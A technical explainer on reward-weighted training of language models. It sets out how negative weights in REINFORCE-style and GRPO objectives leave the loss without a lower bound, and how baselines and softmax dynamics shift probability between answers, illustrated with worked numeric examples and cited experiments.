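# Negative weights and unbounded losses in reward-weighted training of language models

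## Reward-weighted likelihood and where negative weights come from

Reward-weighted training is a family of methods for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure rates the answer, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating may come from a program that checks the final result, as in mathematics and coding, or from a second model that predicts human preferences. Developers use these methods to make models better at reasoning, more helpful and less harmful.

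Despite their differences, the methods all multiply the log-likelihood of an answer, which measures how readily the model would produce it, by a weight that reflects how good the answer was. As long as every weight is positive or zero, the training amounts to selective imitation. Many current methods also use negative weights, which lower the probability of bad answers but can leave the training loss without a lower bound.

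### Likelihood and the fine-tuning loss

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write it as

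π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each possible response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. For a response of several thousand tokens this product is inconveniently small, so practitioners take its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. For the three tokens, the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. It is zero for a response the model is certain to give, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

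Supervised fine-tuning starts from responses selected as worth copying and aims to maximise their total log-likelihood under the model. Optimisers conventionally minimise, so the loss is the negative of that total, the sum of −log π(y | x) over the examples. Probabilities are at most 1, so every term of this loss is at least zero.

### Adding a weight

Reward-weighted training puts a number w in front of each term:

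L = −Σ w(x, y) · log π(y | x)

The appendix of *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) calls a loss of this form "advantage-weighted negative log-likelihood". A gradient descent step on L moves the parameters along w · ∇log π(y | x) for each response. A positive weight raises the response's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a response with zero weight contributes nothing to the step. Weights of larger magnitude contribute proportionally more.

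Ordinary fine-tuning is reward-weighted likelihood with every weight set to 1, as Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leftover Lunch*. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) extends the comparison to several training methods and classifies them by the source of their responses and the coefficient each applies to the gradient. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers reinforces all of them equally and does not use the wrong ones. DeepSeek's own method, described below, also penalises wrong answers.

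The justification for L comes from the quantity that trainers actually care about, the expected reward. For one prompt this is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible responses, with r(y) the reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the model itself. A trainer can therefore sample some responses, weight them by their rewards, take a step on L, and on average increase the expected reward. Ronald Williams published this method as REINFORCE in 1992. The gradients of L and the expected reward agree on average at the model that produced the samples. The value of L is not the expected reward, however, and once the model has moved away from the one that produced the samples, improving L may no longer raise the expected reward.

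### Behaviour policy and current policy

The current policy, π, is the model being trained, and the behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced the responses. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) calls training on-policy if μ stays equal to π as π changes, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy data most often comes from an older copy of the same model, but it can also come from a different model.

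*C-GRPO* (2026) stays on-policy by drawing fresh samples at every step, so it needs no correction for a mismatch. This is inefficient because each update must wait for the model to generate responses and the scorer to score them, which can take minutes or hours in code generation or web tasks, as Arnal and colleagues note. The trainer also uses each response for only one update before discarding it.

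Most large training runs therefore compromise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, each round of sampling yields 8,192 answers, which the trainers split into 16 batches and use one after another. Only the first of the 16 updates uses answers from the current model, and by the last update the answers come from a model 15 updates old. Arnal and colleagues refreshed μ only every 250 training steps in their experiments.

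The usual correction multiplies each term by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. DeepSeek's method applies these ratios and limits, or clips, their effect. When the two policies are the same, every ratio equals 1 and the gradient is that of the plain weighted loss, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. L is therefore a fair model of these algorithms at the start of each round and a rougher one later.

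### Where negative weights come from

Negative weights come most directly from the reward itself. Le Roux and colleagues give a correct answer +1 and an incorrect one −1 and use these numbers as weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same rewards and splits the training objective into two parts. One part increases the probability of correct responses, much as supervised fine-tuning does, and the other reduces the probability of incorrect responses.

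Rewards that never go below zero can still produce negative weights, because most trainers subtract a baseline, V, to reduce noise, and use w = r − V. Suppose all rewards for a prompt lie between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, training strongly raises the probability of every sampled response, including the worst, and the useful difference between 9 and 10 only emerges after a great many samples. Subtracting 9.5 keeps that difference and removes the increase they all share. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it.

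The baseline adds no bias when the samples come from π. It contributes V · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) to the average gradient. That sum equals Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because total probability is always 1. If the samples come from μ instead, the sum becomes Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y), which is generally not zero, so the choice of V changes what the model learns. Arnal and colleagues illustrate this with rewards of 1 and 0. Setting V = 0 gives supervised learning on the successes and ignores the failures, while V = 1 ignores the successes and only makes the failures less likely.

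A natural choice for V is the reward the model can expect on that prompt. The weight is then the advantage, which Baheti and colleagues define as the actual reward minus the estimated expected reward. A response with a negative advantage scored below what the model usually achieves, though it may still be good in absolute terms. In every experiment, Baheti and colleagues found that a "non-trivial" part of their pre-existing training data had a negative advantage, and they discarded it.

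Estimating the expected reward used to require a second network, typically about the same size as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* replaced this network with the mean reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts this mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Because the mean is subtracted, any group with unequal rewards contains at least one negative weight.

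Some weighting rules never produce negative weights, because they either use nonnegative raw rewards or exponentiate the reward or the advantage, which turns even a very low score into a small positive weight. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, tested such rules on recommendation problems with up to a million items and found them far less sensitive to batch size and learning rate than objectives that estimate the expected reward directly.

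### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times, and a checker gives reward 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the six wrong ones. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives each correct answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.25. The other rules give the same eight answers different weights.

| Rule for the weight | Each of the 2 correct answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers | Sum over all 8 |
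|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 or 0, unchanged | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Reward +1 or −1, unchanged | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Reward (1 or 0) minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Reward (1 or 0) minus mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Exponential of the advantage (+0.75 or −0.25) | +2.12 | +0.78 | +8.9 |

With the group mean as baseline, a wrong answer carries a third of the weight of a correct one, but there are three times as many wrong answers, so the upward and downward weights total 1.5 each and cancel. The "other seven" rule, known as leave-one-out, excludes an answer's own reward from its baseline. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the resulting weights always equal the group-mean weights times a constant, here 8/7, which a small change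 in the learning rate can offset. Rewards of +1 and −1 would also change little, because subtracting their mean gives weights of +1.5 and −0.5, exactly double the original ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor differs from question to question. In the example it is 0.43, which multiplies every weight by 2.3. The factor is 3.0 when one answer in eight is correct and 2.0 when four are. The division therefore gives more influence to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard this as a bias and drop the division, so the weights in the example stay at +0.75 and −0.25. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a very small divisor can make the gradients unstable.

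Liu and colleagues also object to GRPO dividing each response's contribution by its length in tokens. This matters particularly for negative weights, because a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one, and over time the model drifts towards longer wrong answers.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero. Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, eight wrong answers instead each get a weight of −1, and the group has no positive weights to offset them.

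### Why trainers want the negative part

The first argument for negative weights is that training only on correct answers wastes computation. On a hard problem most samples are wrong, and a wrong answer takes as much computation to generate as a correct one of the same length. *DeepSeek-R1* allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens at first and twice that later. The model it describes began training with 15.6% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At that rate, 16 attempts at a question contain two or three correct answers. Training only on those discards the other 13 or 14, which Le Roux and colleagues call "wasted inference". Methods that keep only the best of k samples, which Ahmadian and colleagues use as a comparison, discard k − 1 of them.

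On the hardest problems, there may be no correct attempts to imitate. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. It learns nothing from such a group through imitation or with weights centred on the group mean. A weight of −1 on each failed attempt does train the model, but only to move away from those attempts.

How useful it is to lower the probability of a wrong answer depends on which model produced it. A wrong answer sampled on-policy is one the model currently gives, so lowering its probability shifts probability to other answers. Arnal and colleagues expect less benefit from training against a different model's failures, because the current model may never have been likely to make them.

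## Why one negative weight leaves the loss without a lower bound

The ordinary fine-tuning loss cannot fall below zero. A negative weight reverses the sign of a response's term, which can then fall without limit. An optimiser can keep lowering the loss by making one bad answer less and less likely, even if good answers also become less likely.

### The condition and its proof

Take one prompt with a finite list of at least two possible responses, as any model with a maximum length has. The same response can occur several times in the training data, sometimes with different weights, so the relevant number is its net weight W(y), the sum of the weights of all its copies. An answer that an unreliable scorer marks +1 twice and −1 once has a net weight of +1. In these terms the loss is

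L = −Σ W(y) · log π(y)

Assume for the moment that the model can assign the responses any positive probabilities that sum to 1. Then L is bounded below exactly when no net weight is negative.

Suppose first that every net weight is positive or zero. Since log π(y) is at most zero, every term of the loss L is at least zero, and so is L. Unless all the weights are zero, L is lowest when π(y) = W(y)/b, where b is the total weight. At that minimum, a response with three quarters of the total weight has three quarters of the probability.

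Suppose that some response B has a negative net weight and probability ε, and that the other responses share the remaining 1 − ε in fixed positive proportions. As ε approaches zero, the other probabilities approach fixed positive numbers, so their terms in the loss approach finite limits. B's term is |W(B)| · log ε, which falls without limit. Each tenfold cut in ε lowers it by about 2.3 · |W(B)|, so L has no lower bound.

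A negative net weight of any size removes the lower bound. With a weight of −0.01 instead of −1, each tenfold cut in the answer's probability still lowers the loss, but by 0.023 instead of 2.3. Adding a hundred good answers with weight +1 does not restore the bound. When W(B) is negative and the total weight is positive, the formula W(B)/b gives B a negative probability, which no model can have. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same boundary in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* by analysing the dynamics of training. They calculate where the attraction of good samples and the repulsion of bad ones would balance, and prove that training has no finite equilibrium if this point lies outside the range the model can reach.

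Of the six weighting rules applied earlier to the eight answers, only the unchanged reward of 1 or 0 and the exponential of the advantage give a loss with a lower bound. The other four put a negative weight on every wrong answer. GRPO also uses negative weights, but its loss has a lower bound because it multiplies them by clipped importance ratios instead of log-likelihoods.

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for a dataset with many prompts. The proof sends the probability of one bad response to zero while every other response in the data stays above a fixed probability, and it assumes a model expressive enough to allow this. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so lowering B's probability often lowers the probability of similar answers as well. But the loss still has no lower bound if there is some way to change the parameters that sends B's probability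 to zero while the rewarded answers stay above a fixed probability. In a long response, sending one token's probability to zero can be enough, because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Three responses in numbers

Let A be a correct answer with weight +1, B a wrong answer with weight −1, and C an answer that never appeared in the data and so has no weight. The loss is L = −log π(A) + log π(B). The last column gives the expected reward, assuming C is also wrong and would score −1.

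| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Loss | Expected reward if C is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | one in a million | about 0.6 | −12.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | one in a million | about 0.9 | −11.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.001 | one in a trillion | about 0.999 | −20.7 | −0.998 |

From the first row to the third, the correct answer becomes a quarter as likely, yet the loss improves from 0 to −11.5. The last row has the lowest loss, even though the model almost never gives the correct answer there.

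This happens because L equals the logarithm of π(B)/π(A), which falls whenever π(B) shrinks by a larger factor than π(A). From the second row to the last, π(A) shrinks by a factor of 400, which adds 6.0 to the loss, while π(B) shrinks by a factor of a million, which subtracts 13.8.

Probability moves from A and B to C, about which the loss contains no information. If C were correct, the expected reward in the last three rows would be close to +1, but the loss would be the same.

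π(A) does not have to fall. The second row has a lower loss than the third with the same π(B), and a gradient step on A's own term raises π(A). The example shows only that a falling loss is not evidence of a better model. In practice, the change in π(A) depends on how training moves the probabilities, and in some cases the probabilities stabilize even though the loss keeps falling.

### Pull, push and baseline

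Le Roux and colleagues split the loss into parts that show why it has no lower bound. They write the problem as an objective to maximise and call it "unbounded above". Multiplying that objective by −1 gives a loss that is unbounded below.

The parts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/π(y)) is zero when π equals p, and it grows without limit as π's probability for something that p produces approaches zero. For weights of the form r − V, with samples from the behaviour policy μ, the average loss is

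L = constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) − V · KL(μ‖π)

Here μ⁺ is the behaviour policy μ restricted to responses with positive rewards, with each response's probability weighted by its reward. The coefficient R⁺ is the sum of those rewards, each multiplied by the probability that μ produces the response. μ⁻ and R⁻ are the same quantities for responses with negative rewards, using the rewards' absolute values.

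The R⁺ term pulls the model towards well-rewarded data, as in ordinary imitation, and reaches its minimum of zero when π matches μ⁺. The R⁻ term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as π moves away from the badly rewarded data. Because a divergence has no upper bound, the loss can fall without limit.

The baseline term applies equally to all of μ's responses, whatever their rewards. A positive V pushes the model away from every response in the data, including the good ones, and a negative V pulls it towards all of them. The gradient of this term is zero at π = μ, which matches the earlier result that a baseline adds no bias on-policy.

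Subtracting a negative baseline V from the reward r makes the negative weights smaller, but the loss has no lower bound while any weight is still negative. With rewards of +1 and −1, V = −0.5 gives weights of +1.5 and −0.5, so the loss is still unbounded below. At V = −1 the weights are +2 and 0, so the wrong answers no longer contribute to the loss and it has a lower bound again. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that, for rewards in general, guaranteed stability requires r − V to be at least zero for every response, and that such a baseline in effect removes the negative samples from the data.

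They also trained a model on the unprotected loss. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, produced 16 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The weights were +1 and −1 as before, with no baseline, and about a third of the solutions were incorrect. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the one that had written the solutions. By the end, most outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. They had capped the size of each gradient, a common safeguard, but a cap shortens each step without limiting how far the model can move over many steps.

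### The same failure in molecule generators

The problem also arises outside text. Wa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization*, fine-tuned three generators of drug-like molecules by multiplying each generator's own pretraining loss by a weight. In one variant the weight was the molecule's standardised score, which is negative for below-average molecules. They prove that if the pretraining loss is non-negative and has no upper limit, a single negative weight leaves the total loss without a lower bound, provided the other terms stay finite. If all weights are zero or more, the total cannot fall below zero. In their training records, the loss of the standardised-score variant fell below zero and kept falling, while the losses of the other variants stayed bounded.

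Negative weights led to worse molecules on only one of the three generators. Wa and colleagues measured how closely the best 1,000 molecules matched the three-dimensional shape of a known drug. On InVirtuoGen, signed weights improved the average score over the generator's usual optimiser by only 0.003, compared with 0.049 when the negative weights were set to zero and 0.076 when all selected molecules were weighted equally. On the other two generators, signed weights did about as well as positive ones. Both gained 0.088 on SAFE-GPT, while on GenMol signed weights gained 0.012 and positive weights gained 0.010.

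InVirtuoGen's retained pool of molecules may account for this. The signed runs on SAFE-GPT and GenMol used each batch of new molecules for a single step, while InVirtuoGen learned from a pool of its best molecules, so training could lower the same molecule's probability round after round. Negative weights also train the generator against below-average members of the pool, which are still among the best molecules found so far. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

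The argument requires the other terms to stay finite, and for some common losses they don't. Suppose a model predicts a single number D and its loss is a weighted squared error, with weight +2 on the target 0 and −1 on the target 1. The loss is 2D² − (D − 1)² = (D + 1)² − 2, which never falls below −2. Moving D far from 1 also moves it far from 0, and the positive term grows faster because its weight is larger. With weights of +1 and −2, the loss falls without limit.

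For squared error, the sign of the total weight therefore determines whether the loss has a lower bound. *GeMPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for diffusion models, likewise separates its cases by the sign of the average weight. It describes an unbounded loss with a "repelling" effect, which it argues can help by encouraging exploration. With log-likelihood, unlike squared error, no positive weight on A is large enough to offset a negative weight on B, because a model can send B's probability to zero while keeping A's where it is.

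### Why on-policy training escapes

On-policy REINFORCE also uses negative rewards, but its true objective is bounded. That objective, the expected reward J, is an average of rewards, so it always lies between the lowest and highest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, J cannot exceed +1. Once B is very unlikely, removing its remaining probability barely increases J.

Fresh sampling has the same effect in practice because, as Le Roux and colleagues point out, new samples are unlikely to include a response with a very small probability. If the model gives B once in a million answers, training on fresh samples pushes B's probability down about once per million samples, whereas training on a fixed dataset that contains B does so on every pass.

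The difference is visible in the size of the push. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Treat B as a single option with logit z and probability p, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Then

p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S)  and  log p = z − log(eᶻ + S)

Differentiating with respect to z gives 1 − p for log p, and p(1 − p) for p itself.

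With a weight of −1, B contributes +log p to the loss, and gradient descent lowers B's logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p. If we instead maximize expected reward, with a reward of −1 for B and 0 for everything else, the objective is J = −p, and the gradient that lowers B's logit has magnitude p(1 − p).

| Probability of B | Push from the weighted log-likelihood, 1 − p | Push from the expected reward, p(1 − p) |
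|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| one in a million | about 1 | about 0.000001 |

As B's probability p approaches 0, the push from the weighted log-likelihood grows towards 1, while the push from the expected reward shrinks towards 0. The two columns differ by a factor of p, which is how often an on-policy trainer would sample B. *From log π to π* (2026) describes the same contrast in general terms, with supervised fine-tuning operating on the unbounded log-probability and reinforcement learning on the bounded probability.

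With a weight of −1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Liu and colleagues, in *RIFT*, describe the failure as a "gradient explosion" because the derivative with respect to the probability p is proportional to 1/p. But the optimiser changes p only through the logits, and the softmax contributes a factor of p(1 − p), so the p cancels. Huo and colleagues make this point by comparing softmax policies with Gaussian policies, which are common in robot control and whose gradients do grow without limit as the model moves away from a bad action.

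Huo and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a language model on the same negative sample never weakens that sample's push on the logits. They also checked the gradients of a model that plays Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. When failed answers all had the same negative weight, even very unlikely ones still produced substantial gradients.

### Where the two objectives agree

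The plain weighted loss and the expected reward have matching gradients when π equals μ, but generally not elsewhere. In the three-response example, let μ be the starting distribution of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and give C a reward of 0. Counting the contributions of both A and B, each objective at first pushes B's logit down with a strength of 0.4. Suppose B's probability then falls to 0.01 while A's stays at 0.4. The expected reward now pushes B's logit down with a strength of 0.014, but the weighted loss still pushes with a strength of 0.4 because it averages over the old samples.

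Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, examine which off-policy updates leave the optimal policy unchanged once training reaches it. They prove that, without a penalty for departing from a reference model, such an update must weight each response by the importance ratio of the whole response, up to a constant factor. In the example, a model that always answers A is optimal. The ratio for B is then zero, so B no longer contributes to the update, whereas under the plain loss it still does.

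The ratio corrects the objective but adds noise, because it is a product over all the tokens of a response and small differences compound. If the current model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues consider the ratio too noisy to be practical for language models. They show that a penalty for departing from a reference model, combined with a suitable baseline, also keeps the optimum in place.

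The factor of p weakens the push towards good answers as much as the push away from bad ones. The expected reward gives almost no gradient towards a correct answer with a probability of one in a million, and Le Roux and colleagues note that the model can take a long time to learn such an answer. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares REINFORCE with maximum likelihood on a small simulated choice problem. REINFORCE made more conservative updates, but when two actions were correct it favoured the likelier one, while maximum likelihood tended to raise the probability of the less likely one. Trainers thus have a reason to keep the logarithm for good answers, even though it leaves the loss without a lower bound for bad ones.

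## What happens to the model's probabilities as the loss falls

A loss can fall forever without harming the model. If the probability of a wrong answer drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, the loss keeps falling, but nobody using the model will notice. Any harm comes from changes in the probabilities of the other answers.

### The total weight decides where training ends

Arnal and colleagues work this out exactly for a simple policy with one freely adjustable logit for each response to a single prompt. The training responses come from a fixed behaviour policy μ, and each response y has weight r(y) − V, where r(y) is its reward and V is the baseline. Multiplying this weight by the probability that μ produces y gives a(y) = μ(y) · (r(y) − V). The sum of a(y) over all responses is the total weight b, which equals the average reward under μ minus V.

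A gradient step on the loss changes the logit of response y in proportion to

a(y) − b · π(y)

The number a(y) is fixed during training, while b · π(y) changes with the policy. Arnal and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the sign of b.

If b is positive, b · π(y) acts as a brake. The likelier a response becomes, the weaker the upward push on its logit, and the probabilities converge to

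π(y) = max(a(y) − τ, 0) / b

where τ is the number that makes them sum to 1. When no weight is negative, τ is zero and the limit is the minimum found earlier, a(y)/b. When some weights are negative, the limit gives those responses zero probability, and subtracts τ from a(y) for every other response so that the total still comes to 1.

If b is zero, each logit changes at a constant rate a(y), and the probability of the response with the largest a(y) approaches 1, unless several responses are tied for the largest.

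If b is negative, this effect reverses, and the logits of responses that are already likely rise faster. The policy usually converges to a single response, and which one depends on the initial policy.

The proof for non-zero b uses the quantity Σ a(y)π(y) − (b/2) Σ π(y)², which never decreases during training if the steps are small. Unlike the loss, this quantity contains no logarithms, so it is bounded, and the probabilities must converge.

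### Three answers under six baselines

Suppose μ gives a common correct answer with probability 0.5, a rarer correct answer with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8.

| Baseline V | Total weight b | Limit for the common correct answer | Limit for the rarer correct answer | Limit for the wrong answer |
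|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

At V = 0.5, the values of a(y) are 0.25, 0.15 and −0.1, which sum to b = 0.3. With τ = 0.05, the limiting probabilities of the two correct answers are 0.20/0.3 = 2/3 and 0.10/0.3 = 1/3. The loss has no lower bound because the wrong answer has a negative weight. With a step size of 1, the loss keeps falling, eventually by about 0.015 per step, but the probabilities of the correct answers still converge, and their sum approaches 1.

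Raising the baseline makes the policy narrower. Both correct answers have the same reward, but the more common one gains probability while the rarer one loses it, and from V = 0.75 upwards the rarer one disappears. At V = 0.8 it disappears even though its weight is positive and its logit rises by 0.06 per step, because the more common answer's logit rises faster, by 0.1 per step.

At V = 0.9, training that starts from μ ends with all the probability on the common correct answer. If the wrong answer is already negligible, training ends on the rarer correct answer only if that answer starts with a probability above 0.6. At V = 1, the correct answers have zero weight, so the data are used only to lower the probability of the wrong one. Training still moves all the probability to whichever correct answer starts out more likely.

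In this example the expected reward reaches 1 under every baseline in the table, but a high baseline reduces the variety of responses. The choice of baseline matters more with finer-grained rewards. For positive b, Arnal and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the limit is at least that of μ, but this guarantee no longer holds when the baseline is above the average reward. The limit policy gives a response nonzero probability only if its reward exceeds V + τ/μ(y), so a rare response needs a higher reward than a common one. If the trainer then samples new data from the limit policy and trains again, responses with zero probability stay at zero. Repeated rounds therefore converge on the best reward among the remaining responses, which is the best reward overall only if the baseline was low enough. A very low baseline is safe, but the policy improves slowly.

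In the earlier example of eight answers to one question, b is negative when the weights are +1 and −1 with no baseline, and zero when the group mean is subtracted. The group mean, which is the most common baseline, therefore puts training on the boundary between converging to a mixture of answers and collapsing onto one.

### A hundred arms and two language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theorem on a bandit, a simulated problem in which the policy picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. They used 100 arms with random average rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy was about 20,000 times as likely to pick its most probable arm as its least probable one, and its average reward was about 0.54.

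Below 0.54, a higher baseline generally gave a higher final reward, up to about 0.89, compared with a reward of 0.999 for the best arm. The final policy used many arms when the baseline was just below 0.54, but only one once the baseline reached 0.54.

They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps, sampling from the latest policy at the start of each round. With baselines below the average reward, the policy improved from round to round. With baselines at or above it, the policy settled on a mediocre arm in the first round and stayed there. Runs with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just under the average, also ended with lower reward than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less, which suggests that some good arms had disappeared too early.

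The language-model experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. The models wrote eight answers per problem and received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Each answer's weight was its reward minus a baseline, which was the mean reward of the eight answers with a small adjustment. A fresh copy of the model became the behaviour policy every 250 training steps, so at 128 answers per step each copy supplied 32,000 answers.

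As in the bandit, training accuracy improved as the baseline rose toward the group mean, and test accuracy improved too, though less. With the baseline at or above the group mean, accuracy on both sets collapsed, and sooner for higher baselines. On Llama 8B, all seven runs with the group mean as baseline collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 trained stably. Further runs on Llama 3.2 3B and on 142,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection showed the same pattern.

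Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds a little imitation of every sampled answer. If two of eight answers are correct, the weights rise from +1.5 to +1.6 for the correct answers and from −0.5 to −0.4 for the wrong ones. The wrong answers still have negative weights, so the loss of the seven stable runs had no lower bound either, but the total weight of each group of eight rose from 0 to +0.8.

The collapse occurs where the theorem predicts, but accuracy falls when it should have risen. If every prompt had its own logits, a total weight of zero would concentrate the policy on a response with a positive weight, which here means a correct one. Arnal and colleagues attribute the drop to lost diversity, which is harmless in a single choice problem but not in a model that has to answer many different questions.

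A language model can collapse even when the total weight is positive. In the experiment by Le Roux and colleagues on grade-school problems, the model collapsed with an average weight of about +1/3. This may be partly because the total weight was still negative on any question that the model got wrong more than half the time. A real model also differs from the one in the theorem in two ways. Its responses share parameters, so changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others, and a few large steps may be enough to shift probability between answers that are not in the data.

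### Where the removed probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one option, the others must gain the same amount in total. They do not necessarily all gain. Consider a model choosing its next token among four options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. A step of size 1 on the logits, with weight −1 on one option, has these results:

| | Option at 0.6 | Option at 0.3 | Option at 0.09 | Option at 0.01 |
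|---|---|---|---|---|
| After penalising the option at 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After penalising the option at 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Penalising the least likely of the four options lowers its probability by less than 0.008 but raises the most likely option's probability by 0.083. About nine tenths of that increase comes from the two middle options, even though they weren't penalised. Penalising the most likely option raises the probabilities of the other three.

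Both results follow from the softmax gradient. As before, the penalised option's logit falls by 1 minus its probability. Every other logit rises by that option's own probability. Penalising the option at 0.01 therefore changes the four logits by +0.6, +0.3, +0.09 and −0.99. Because probabilities must sum to 1, an option gains only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each option counted according to its probability. For a small step, this means that an unpenalised option gains exactly when

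its probability > (sum of all squared probabilities) − (probability of the penalised option)

The squared probabilities sum to 0.458 here. When the penalised option has probability 0.01, only options with probability above 0.448 gain, and there is just one. When the penalised option has probability 0.6, the right-hand side is negative, so every other option gains.

The condition also shows that a penalty harms the alternatives most when the distribution is concentrated on one option and the penalised option is very unlikely. The concentration raises the threshold by increasing the sum of squares, and the unlikely option does little to lower it. If a model instead spreads nearly all its probability evenly over several good options, penalising one of them mostly helps the rest. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for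 a single policy-gradient step.

Fresh samples reduce the problem because they rarely include unlikely tokens, but negative updates still favour likely tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative GRPO update raises each alternative token's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the penalised token was not the model's top choice, the top choice's logit rises most.

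### The squeezing effect in preference training

When training pushes down an already unlikely response, probability flows to the model's top choice. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect and proved that, in a softmax classifier, a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised class and always raises that of the most likely of the other classes. The remaining classes may gain or lose probability. If all classes start out equally likely, the unpenalised ones share the gain equally, but if one unpenalised class holds nearly all the probability, every other class loses some.

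A small simulation with 50 classes illustrates the difference between penalising a likely class and an unlikely one. The classifier started with high confidence in a handful of classes between 5 and 11, with class 11 the most likely. Penalising class 11 moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

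Ren and Sutherland used the effect to explain why long training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made preferred responses less likely along with rejected ones, as several research groups had found. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-likelihoods relative to a reference model. Its gradient gives the preferred response a positive weight and the rejected one a negative weight of equal size, and both weights shrink as the gap grows. The preferred responses became less likely even though the DPO loss never falls below zero.

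To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs written by other models or people. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random words. All of these became less likely during DPO, although the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept growing.

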